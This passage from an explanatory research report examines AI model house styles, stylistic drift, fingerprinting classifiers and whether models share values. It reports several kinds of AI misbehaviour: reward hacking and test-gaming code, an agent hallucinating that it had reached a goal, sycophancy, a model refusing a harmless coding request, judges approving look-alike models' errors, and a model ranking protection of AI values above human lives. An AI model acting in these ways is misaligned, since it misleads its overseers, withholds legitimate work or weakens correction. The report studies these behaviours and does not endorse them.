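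Fresh human text also lowers the phrase's frequency. If each round's fine-tuning data is half human writing, which uses the phrase 1% of the time, and half output from the newly rewarded model, the phrase levels off at about 23%. With 80% human writing, it levels off at about 1.7%.

This assumes that human writing stays the same, but there is evidence that human language has already changed. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation screened for unscripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a short chat with a bot also led participants to adopt its words. New human data may therefore contain some of the habits a developer wants to dilute.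 It may also spread the words one developer's model favours to other developers' models, which would make those words less distinctive.

Growth slows as a phrase becomes common. When a phrase appears in 90% of outputs, all eight attempts in a GRPO group contain it about 43% of the time, and in those groups its bonus cancels out.

### Reward over-optimisation

When a policy optimises an imperfect reward too far, its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. The problem is older than chatbots. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* discussed misspecified rewards in 2016.

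Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised policies against a smaller model, its scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. For selection of the best of several answers, the large model's score approximately followed

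$$R = d\,(a - b'd)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b'$ are constants fitted to the data. This score peaks at $d = a/2b'$ and falls back to its starting value at $d = a/b'$. For reinforcement learning, they replaced the last $d$ with $\log d$.

Over-optimisation concerns quality, and a developer's models can become distinctive without becoming worse. For example, a charming phrase may spread while the rest of the answers stays the same. Two developers' models could also get worse in the same way without becoming less alike. But pushing a reward too hard can turn small differences between evaluators into larger differences between policies, as the growing disagreement among Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models suggests.

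More capable models may also find biases that weaker ones missed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game-playing agent trained with a reward model that researchers had distilled from a language model's judgments of progress. The agent got credit for reaching a character called the Oracle by hallucinating that it was there, a trick that earlier algorithms had not found. A bias in an evaluator may have no visible effect for several model generations and then suddenly change how an agent behaves.

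Variety can also shrink without repeated training. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which rewriting by language models reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. The rewriting made texts more alike, but it is a separate question whether rewriting by different models would also make their outputs more like one another's. The answer determines whether the loss of variety produces several house styles or one common style.

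### Removing a learned habit

OpenAI's instruction to Codex suppressed the goblins without removing the tendency to produce them. The company published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblins back. Zhao and colleagues found a similar limit with a more serious behaviour. They trained a model to accept every harmful request, then told it in a system prompt to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none.

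Changing the training is more likely to affect the tendency itself, but OpenAI's account includes no measurements for a model trained entirely after the fixes. Wu and colleagues' review, which covers evidence up to 1 October 2026, describes complaints about dense wording and repeated explanations in GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model. It also notes that few comparable measurements exist for new releases, so the lack of goblin complaints in the review is weak evidence that the fixes worked.

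A developer can also try to keep a habit from spreading. Zhao and colleagues trained models under one prompt while penalising changes in how they answered when given no system prompt. They tested this with goblins as the target habit and "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt. The habit's rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% for Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% for Llama, but it remained just as common under the training prompt.

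They tried the same idea in reinforcement learning on programming problems, using a grader that models could trick. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy under the training prompt from 38.0% to 45.4%, but 49.8% of answers cheated. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model eliminated the cheating but limited accuracy to 40.7%. With the penalty on default behaviour, accuracy was 44.2% and cheating 0.2%. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the small differences in accuracy are less certain than the fall in cheating.

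Some habits may return because evaluators continue to reward them. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in spring 2025. In October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, the company was again reducing flattery, in the GPT-6 version of ChatGPT for free users. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred assistants that validated them, even though the validation made them less willing to repair conflicts. The 11 models in that study endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did on average. Flattery is therefore hard to remove, but if most developers' models share it, it does not distinguish one developer's models from another's.

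Few changes in style get an investigation as detailed as the one into goblins. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* described another change in August 2026, but its writer could only suggest a reason.

### Whether a verbal tic reveals deeper standards

Wu and colleagues point out that banning words can change a model's vocabulary without changing its judgements. OpenAI reports how often its models used creature words, but not how the models judged answers containing them. To find out whether GPT-5.5's judgements had changed, researchers would need to have it choose between other models' answers with and without creature metaphors.

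The LessWrong post *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that the case matters mainly for the process it exposed. A reward for one personality changed a model's behaviour elsewhere, and people noticed because the result was a single, searchable noun. The post predicts similar but less visible effects, such as changes in how often a model uses tools or how confident it sounds. It also suggests, as a guess, that such effects are much more common than the known cases indicate. One discovered case isn't enough to estimate how many remain undiscovered, but easily noticed habits are more likely to be found.

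Zhao and colleagues' experiments support the point about process. The researchers applied the same two-stage training to reward hacking, in which a model writes code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Training under a persona prompt alone produced this behaviour in 27.0% of answers under other prompts. When that training followed an earlier round without a system prompt, the figure was 71.0%. Whether a model cheats on a test is closer to a standard of work than its choice of metaphors is, and the cheating spread in much the same way.

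A change in a model's tone can also affect its judgement. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, researchers fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they affirmed users' false beliefs more often, although their scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) makes a related claim about training on expressions of feeling.

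Warmth is obviously connected to agreeing with people, though, while goblins have no similar connection to any standard of good work. A tic like that is good evidence that a narrow reward can affect a model broadly, but it does little to show that the model has come to value different things.

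## Measuring house styles and their drift

OpenAI could trace its models' habit of mentioning goblins by counting one word, but only because someone had noticed the word. A house style may also include habits that nobody has noticed, such as slightly longer sentences or fewer headings. Researchers can look for these by training a classifier to identify which model wrote each text. If the classifier does better than chance on texts it wasn't trained on, the models must write differently in some way, even if nobody can say how.

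### Telling models apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 answers from each to classify which model had written an answer, then tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When there were only two of the five models to choose between, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

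The classifier had more trouble telling apart models from the same developer. It was right 59.8% of the time among four sizes of Qwen 2.5, compared with 96.3% among four similarly sized models from different developers. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. This fits the idea that each developer has a house style, but the evaluator may not be the cause, because models in one family also share pretraining data and methods.

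For two models, the accuracy has an exact interpretation. Let $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ be the probabilities with which they give answer $y$. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|$$

which is 0 if the models behave identically and 1 if they never give the same answer. When each model wrote half of the texts, the best possible classifier is right with probability $\frac{1}{2}(1+\mathrm{TV})$. Sun and colleagues' classifier told GPT-4o from Claude with 99.3% accuracy, so on those prompts the distance was at least about 0.986. But trivial differences count in full. If one of two otherwise identical models ended every answer with an extra space, the distance would be 1.

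To find out what gives a model away, Sun and colleagues altered the answers and trained classifiers on the altered texts. The results for the five chat models were as follows:

| Text the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
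| Chinese translations | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Word choice matters a great deal in telling models apart. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "such as", Claude favoured "according to" and "based on", and a simple classifier that used only words and pairs of words reached 85.5% accuracy. Paraphrasing and translation replace many of those words but barely reduce accuracy, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' responses also differ in meaning. That difference could lie in how much detail a model gives and in what order, since a paraphrase usually keeps both. Summaries remove much of that detail, and accuracy falls much further.

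A classifier this sensitive might find differences everywhere, so the researchers also tested it on answers from a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, generated with different sampling methods. It could tell two methods apart at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also showed that post-training can remove or create a recognisable style. After they fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. Guessing gives 50% here, so this is a much weaker result than the identical figure for Qwen. They then fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. However, these models were trained to imitate text, and the experiments did not vary an evaluator.

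*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of ways to identify models, cites evidence that randomness in training can give models recognisable "natural fingerprints" even when they are trained on identical data. High accuracy in telling two models apart therefore shows that they differ, but not that their developers made different choices. A pattern shared by several models from one developer is better evidence of a house style.

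### Attribution in newer work

Sun and colleagues studied chat models from 2024, and research on source classification has continued since. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) introduces ATLAS, a method that learns to model the text of each model family and assigns a new text to the family under which it is most probable. ATLAS is meant to work on later versions of a family that it has never seen, which is possible only if some features of the family's style last from one version to the next. It outperformed earlier methods on two benchmarks. It also identified the known teacher of every distilled model (one trained on another model's outputs) in the tests.

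*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) examines how much identifying information remains in English, Chinese and Persian texts after someone shortens, reformats or partly rewrites them. It notes that recent attempts to carry attribution from one language to another have sometimes failed. A house style measured in English may therefore not describe how the same model writes in Persian.

Models also have distinct styles in code. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a fine-tuned classifier was 95.4% accurate at identifying which of five models had written a program. Agents that exchange code could in principle use its style to recognise one another's developers, but an agent that recognises a partner's style may still be able to work with it.

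The amount of text and the type of classifier also affect whether a model can be identified. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) found that a single response recommending brands was enough to identify the system behind it. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) tried to identify individual models from numerical summaries of single texts. It found clear differences between model families across many texts, but the signal in one text was often too weak or inconsistent. A failure to identify a model may therefore reflect a weak method or too little text.

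### Different wording, similar ideas

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models give strikingly similar answers, which seems to contradict these results. They gave 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow plenty of variety.

They compared the answers with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity:

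$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two texts' embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases. Two models also produced an identical motto for a social media page, but both were Qwen models, so this example does not show convergence between developers.

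Two models can be easy to tell apart even when their answers have much the same content. Suppose that when asked for a metaphor about time, models A and B both compare it to a river in 80% of their answers and to a thief in the other 20%. Model A also has three habits: it opens with "certainly", puts a phrase in bold and closes with a question. Each habit appears independently in 60% of A's answers and 2% of B's. A classifier that labels an answer as A's if it contains at least one of these habits is right for $1-0.4^3 = 93.6\%$ of A's answers and $0.98^3 \approx 94.1\%$ of B's.

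An answer from A and an answer from B express the same idea $0.8^2+0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, as often as two answers from A do. A classifier given only the ideas would therefore have to guess which model wrote an answer. A classifier given the full text would easily detect a house style of this sort, but that would not show whether the two models think differently about time.

### How similar is 0.8?

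A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different prompts. An answer about a new religion and an answer about oxygen in the air will have low similarity whoever writes them. In the current version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline.

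Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a more demanding one from the original answers of 43 of the models. They looked at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas by grouping the embeddings on 50 prompts and, separately, by having Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer on 15 prompts. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.723 by the first method and 0.703 by the second. Many of them passed the thresholds that Jiang and colleagues had treated as signs of convergence:

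| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' pairs | 81% | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labelled by a model | 54% | 20% |

Much, but not all, of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in the same language and at a similar length. The original pairs still passed 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. But the original figures in this table describe repeated answers from one model, so part of the remaining gap may come from models repeating themselves rather than resembling one another.

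The reanalysis also helps explain why classifiers and embeddings seem to give conflicting results. Two answers to different prompts had a similarity of 0.111 if the same model wrote both and 0.109 if different models did. Embeddings used this way barely pick up a house style that a trained classifier would recognise easily. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that style might still make answers on the same topic more similar, and that only a comparison with human answers could show whether it does.

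Nobody has made that comparison yet. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from crowdworkers, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them. People may also favour the river metaphor, which goes back at least to Heraclitus.

The models favour the river as a metaphor for time. It appeared in 80.5% of a new sample of 750 metaphors from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 90.2% of the original data from 43 other models. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the earlier description of two main clusters, river and weaver, because the weaver appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers. They also found "time" to be one of the least varied of twelve topics. If anything, the river's dominance is evidence of a preference that most models share, rather than an idiosyncratic one.

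Jiang and colleagues also measured differences between models more directly. For each prompt, they pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked the 50 most similar to one another. These came from about 8 models on average. The 50 would all come from one model if every model had an entirely distinct style, and from about 22 if the model made no difference. The result suggests that models overlap but remain partly distinct. However, Schaeffer and colleagues note that we do not know how many writers the 50 would come from if 25 truly independent writers had answered instead.

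More recent models also express similar ideas in different words. The analytics firm ModelCompare asked models from several developers for their most controversial opinion about humans, three times each. Tom's Guide's *12 AI models were asked what they really think about humans* reports that 29 of 35 answers made essentially the same point, that people care more about belonging to a group than about the truth. NDTV's *'They Don't Have Principles'* quotes Grok 4.7's version, "Humans would rather be wrong together than right alone", and Kimi K3's, "Humans don't have beliefs; they have memberships". The answers all came from one prompt, which asked for controversy and forbade hedging. Without people's answers to the same prompt, we can't tell how surprising the agreement is.

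Models that agree on a narrow question can also differ in what they write about when given no topic. When *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* left the topic open, most model families often produced creative writing, but DeepSeek's models produced almost none. Qwen's often produced multiple-choice exam questions. A prompt that fixes the topic would not reveal these differences.

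### Describing a style with a judge

A classifier can detect a style without describing it. Sun and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT compare pairs of answers and summarise the differences. ChatGPT described its own answers as detailed and richly formatted, and Claude's as concise and plain. Counts of headings and bold text support part of this description, since many of Claude's answers had neither.

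Other researchers have turned such descriptions into scores. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) provides a public toolkit for measuring personality traits in models. It mentions an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick whose wordy, emoji-filled answers on a public leaderboard had caused concern. It argues that better tools would make such shifts easier to see. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 18 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, and found them more alike in core reasoning than in traits such as sycophancy. It also described each model's communication style with a version of the Myers-Briggs personality test.

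The second study used one powerful language model, which it called an impartial judge, to score every answer against rubrics. But a single judge's score for a trait such as warmth also depends on the judge's preferences and any bias towards related models. Replacing the judge with a newer version can change every model's scores even when the models themselves are unchanged.

Such scores would be more trustworthy with several judges from different families, and with narrower questions. Cao and colleagues found that judges agree more about an answer's attributes than about its overall quality, so a benchmark should depend less on the choice of judge if judges pick the more specific of two answers than if they pick the one with the better personality.

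### From difference to drift

Drift is a change over time from a fixed baseline, so even a perfect measure of the difference between models would not measure it. A classifier may be especially poor at detecting growing differences, because once it can tell two models apart 99% of the time, they could become much more different without its accuracy changing much. Results from different studies are also hard to compare, because accuracy depends on the classifier. Sun and colleagues' best classifier scored 97.1% on the five chat models, while an older one scored 90.8% on the same task.

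To measure drift, researchers need to keep the prompts, sampling settings and measuring tool the same. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request for a metaphor changed the answers' median length to between 0.74 and 3.01 times the original, and made the answers more varied by several measures. A hidden instruction can also change the answers. OpenAI's order to Codex not to mention goblins would look like a change of taste to anyone who saw only Codex's answers.

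To measure drift, researchers also need dated versions of the same model line. Paper Notes' *Same Voice, Different Lab*, a summary of a study that ranked personality traits in nine models, describes a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. Two versions are enough to find a change, but researchers need more to distinguish a steady trend from a single jump. The developer may also have changed the pretraining data, the intended persona and the evaluator between the two versions.

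Suppose that the share of answers with bold headings rises from 30% to 50% between two versions of developer A's model. If other developers' models went from 30% to 45% over the same period, most of the change is common to the whole population. The part that sets A's model apart is only

$$(50-30)-(45-30) = 5 \text{ percentage points}$$

Those 5 points might still be chance. If A trained the same version twice with different random seeds and the results often differed by 4 points, a gap of 5 would be unremarkable. A gap is evidence of drift only if it is larger than different seeds would usually produce, and natural fingerprints in identically trained models are a reason to take chance seriously as an explanation.

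To learn whether the evaluator was responsible, A would have to retrain the new version with a different evaluator and change nothing else. If that model used bold headings in 48% of its answers, switching evaluators would account for about 2 of the 20 points, before allowing for chance. Outsiders can measure the first two figures from a developer's public models, but only someone who controls the training can make this comparison.

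No study covered so far meets all of these conditions for a house style:

| Study | Fixed prompts | Versions over time | Reference population | Null or baseline | Different evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | No | Other developers' models | Guessing, and one model sampled in several ways | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | No | More than 70 models | Answers to unrelated prompts | No |
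| Schaeffer and colleagues | Yes | No | 43 models | Different ideas, but no human answers | No |
| OpenAI, on goblins | No, mostly everyday use | Yes | None | None | No |
| Kim and Choi | Yes | Start and end of training | A paired student | Difference between judges removed | Yes |

Kim and Choi come closest to measuring house styles, but they measured preferences between animals. Judge-swap experiments such as *QUBRIC* could fill this gap if researchers did several training runs with each judge, then trained a classifier to identify which judge was used to train the model that wrote each answer.

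## Whether models share standards and value priorities

Two models with different house styles may still judge work by the same standards. A coding agent that fills its reports with bullet points can agree with a terser partner about which bug to fix first. The claim's fourth premise is that developers' models end up with preferences their partners do not share. Testing it therefore requires comparing the models' values and judgements separately from their styles.

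### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

The main evidence that models' values are becoming more alike comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the outcomes to estimate how often a model would choose one over the other.

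They then tried to place all the outcomes on a single scale, called a utility function. In the statistical model they used, the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one choice to the next around an average $\mu(x)$, with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. Write $d$ for the gap between the two averages, $\mu(x)-\mu(y)$, and $s^2$ for the sum of the two variances. The language model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

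$$\Phi(d/s)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Suppose a model chooses $500,000 over a horse 84% of the time and a horse over a kayak 69% of the time. For simplicity, give every outcome a variance of ½, so that $s$ is 1. Since $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$ and $\Phi(0.5) \approx 0.69$, the money is 1 above the horse and the horse is 0.5 above the kayak. Only differences matter, so we can put the kayak at 0, the horse at 0.5 and the money at 1.5. The model should then choose the money over the kayak $\Phi(1.5) \approx 93\%$ of the time. If it does, one scale describes all three choices. If it usually chooses the kayak instead, its preferences are cyclic and no such scale can describe them.

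A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs, but the scale has only an average and a variance to fit for each outcome, 1,000 numbers in all, so a good fit is unlikely to be an accident. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models got larger, and that circular preferences fell below 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, with smaller sets of outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted scales predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. But the same paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

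Mazeika and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of models' lists of 500 utilities. Across model families, similarity rose with the models' size and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The researchers call this utility convergence and hypothesize that large models learn similar values because their developers pretrain them on overlapping data.

They did not vary the pretraining data to test this, and part of the trend may have a simpler explanation. Smaller models choose less consistently, so their fitted utilities contain more noise. If two models have identical underlying values but half of the variation in each one's measured utilities is noise, the correlation between them will be only about 0.5. If noise falls to 5% in a later pair of models, the correlation rises to about 0.95, even though the underlying values are the same. The large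 models would still agree under this explanation, but the trend would be evidence that measurement improves with size, not that training makes models' values more similar.

### Wording, order and context

A forced choice produces an answer even when a model has no preference. Some models always answer "A" to certain questions, whichever outcome comes first, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50% preference, and the fitted scales predicted new choices better with this averaging. GPT-4o's utilities also remained highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing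 errors, reworded the question and changed the option labels.

Those checks all used forced choices. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it ranked some countries' lives above others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly, and treat forced choices as more revealing evidence. The model may instead be close to indifferent and break ties in a consistent direction. A partner would notice such a preference only when the model had to choose and could not pass the decision to someone else.

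The context of a question affects a model's answers more than the wording does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) reran a smaller version of the utility test on five models, with 50 outcomes. They asked each question on its own and as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a script for a video blog. A model's overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of the outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison of contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also changed, by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for no region in the news article, the Reddit post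 or the plain question.

Two models could therefore differ less from each other on one task than a single model differs from itself across tasks. However, all the models shared some of these shifts. In a related test that ranked countries, all five moved towards the Global South in the video script and towards the Global North when the question stood alone. Partners working on the same task might shift together and still agree.

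Even within one context, a single scale may be too simple to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on factual, aesthetic and moral comparisons. It found inconsistencies that no single utility function could explain, however much noise the function allowed. It also found that two models can agree on average while the separate orderings behind their choices disagree, or disagree on average while those orderings agree. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found large inconsistencies when six models estimated how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. This is weaker evidence about the models' own preferences because they were estimating someone else's.

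### Conflicts between principles

Many of the 500 outcomes are easy to rank. For example, few models would choose an asteroid impact over a kayak. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for harder cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered the requests: five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

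For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers for each value, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). It then matched every model's answer to a point on the scale. If $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$, the disagreement on a request is

$$D = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{standard deviation}\,(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v)$$

Zhang and colleagues counted a $D$ of 1.5 or more as high. If six models score 2 and the other six score 5, $D$ is exactly 1.5. If eleven models score 3 and one scores 6, $D$ is only 0.83. The measure is therefore good at finding requests that split the models into groups, but it usually misses a single model with an unusual standard.

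Of more than 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced one across most of them. These proportions are weak evidence of how often models disagree in everyday use, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict and made some one-sided to increase the pressure. The twelve models also form 66 pairs, so at least one pair is likely to disagree.

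Models from different developers also had different priorities, which is more relevant here. For the high-disagreement requests, Claude 4 Opus listed the values that each answer expressed more distinctly than the others, and the researchers sorted these into 26 categories. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, while OpenAI models more often expressed efficiency and professional or technical excellence. Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth and critical thinking, but with only one model from each of those developers, we cannot tell whether these priorities are typical of the developer's models. The models also differed on other values, such as business effectiveness and social equity, but not by developer.

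A Claude model did the scoring, and the list of values came from Claude's conversations, so another judge might have categorized the answers differently. However, the judge only had to describe answers, and Cao and colleagues found that judges agree much more about descriptions than about which answer is better.

In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues looked for individual models that gave unusual answers. They called an answer an outlier if its score differed by at least 4 points from the scores of at least nine of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers. Grok 4 often complied where most others held back, as when it told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused requests that most others considered harmless. When a student asked for a function to sort a list of numbers for an assignment, it offered to teach the student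 instead. That looks like an idiosyncratic standard, and it could disrupt shared work because a partner that needed the code would not receive it.

### Disagreement and written specifications

Models from one developer also disagreed with each other. OpenAI publishes a long document, called a model spec, that describes how its models should behave. Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against it, using a majority vote of three judges: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They counted an answer as a failure if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row comes from 1,000 requests:

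| Requests | At least one model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five models failed about 4.6 times as often on requests that divided them as on random ones. The rate was 9.7% on the requests with the most disagreement, more than 13 times the 0.7% rate on those with the least. The paper's headline figure of 5 to 13 times more violations comes from these two comparisons.

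When the five models disagree, it is more likely that none of them follows the rules, even though five different answers should give a better chance that at least one does. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules themselves are often at fault. The spec tells models both to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid helping with harm, but for some requests, satisfying one principle violates the other. Such contradictions give no clear direction in training, so models may resolve them differently. The study does not prove that the contradictions caused the disagreement, because a difficult request could both divide models and lead them to break clear rules.

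### Shared errors and approvals

Agents that work together also need to recognise when a piece of work is right. When a task has a correct answer, models seem to share many of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score that corrects for accuracy, because two good models will often agree simply by both being right. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree, then

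$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Take two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time, and they would choose the same wrong option $0.2 \times 0.2 / 3 \approx 1.3\%$ of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42. (The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to every option instead of only their top choices.)

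Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that models agree more on errors when they share characteristics such as a developer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

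This also seems to hold for recent models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option could mislead people in the same way.

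Shared errors also affect which work a model approves. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation reflects the models' accuracy, but each judge still showed a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%. Two agents that make similar errors would therefore probably approve each other's work easily, including its mistakes.

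Agreement is weaker when the standard is open to interpretation. The three judges in the stress test agreed on whether an answer complied with OpenAI's spec in 72.25% of cases, averaged over the pairs of judges. They flagged about 40% of answers, so judges who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 52\%$ of the time. The agreement beyond chance is

$$\frac{0.7225 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

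which matches the figure that Zhang and colleagues report and which they call moderate.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in overall strictness, since Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of answers and the other two judges about 36%. But which judge was stricter varied from case to case. When a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omission violated factual accuracy, while o3 accepted the course because it contained nothing false. When a user asked how banks assess loans, o3 objected that the answer lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the answer. If agents with these standards reviewed each other's work, one might repeatedly send back work that the other considered finished.

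### Easy and contested comparisons

The evidence for convergence and the evidence for difference are compatible, because a similarity score depends mostly on the comparisons that are easy. Suppose two models assign these utilities to three outcomes:

| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty falls by 10% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Scientists discover a new species | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| An asteroid devastates the Earth | −2 | −2 |

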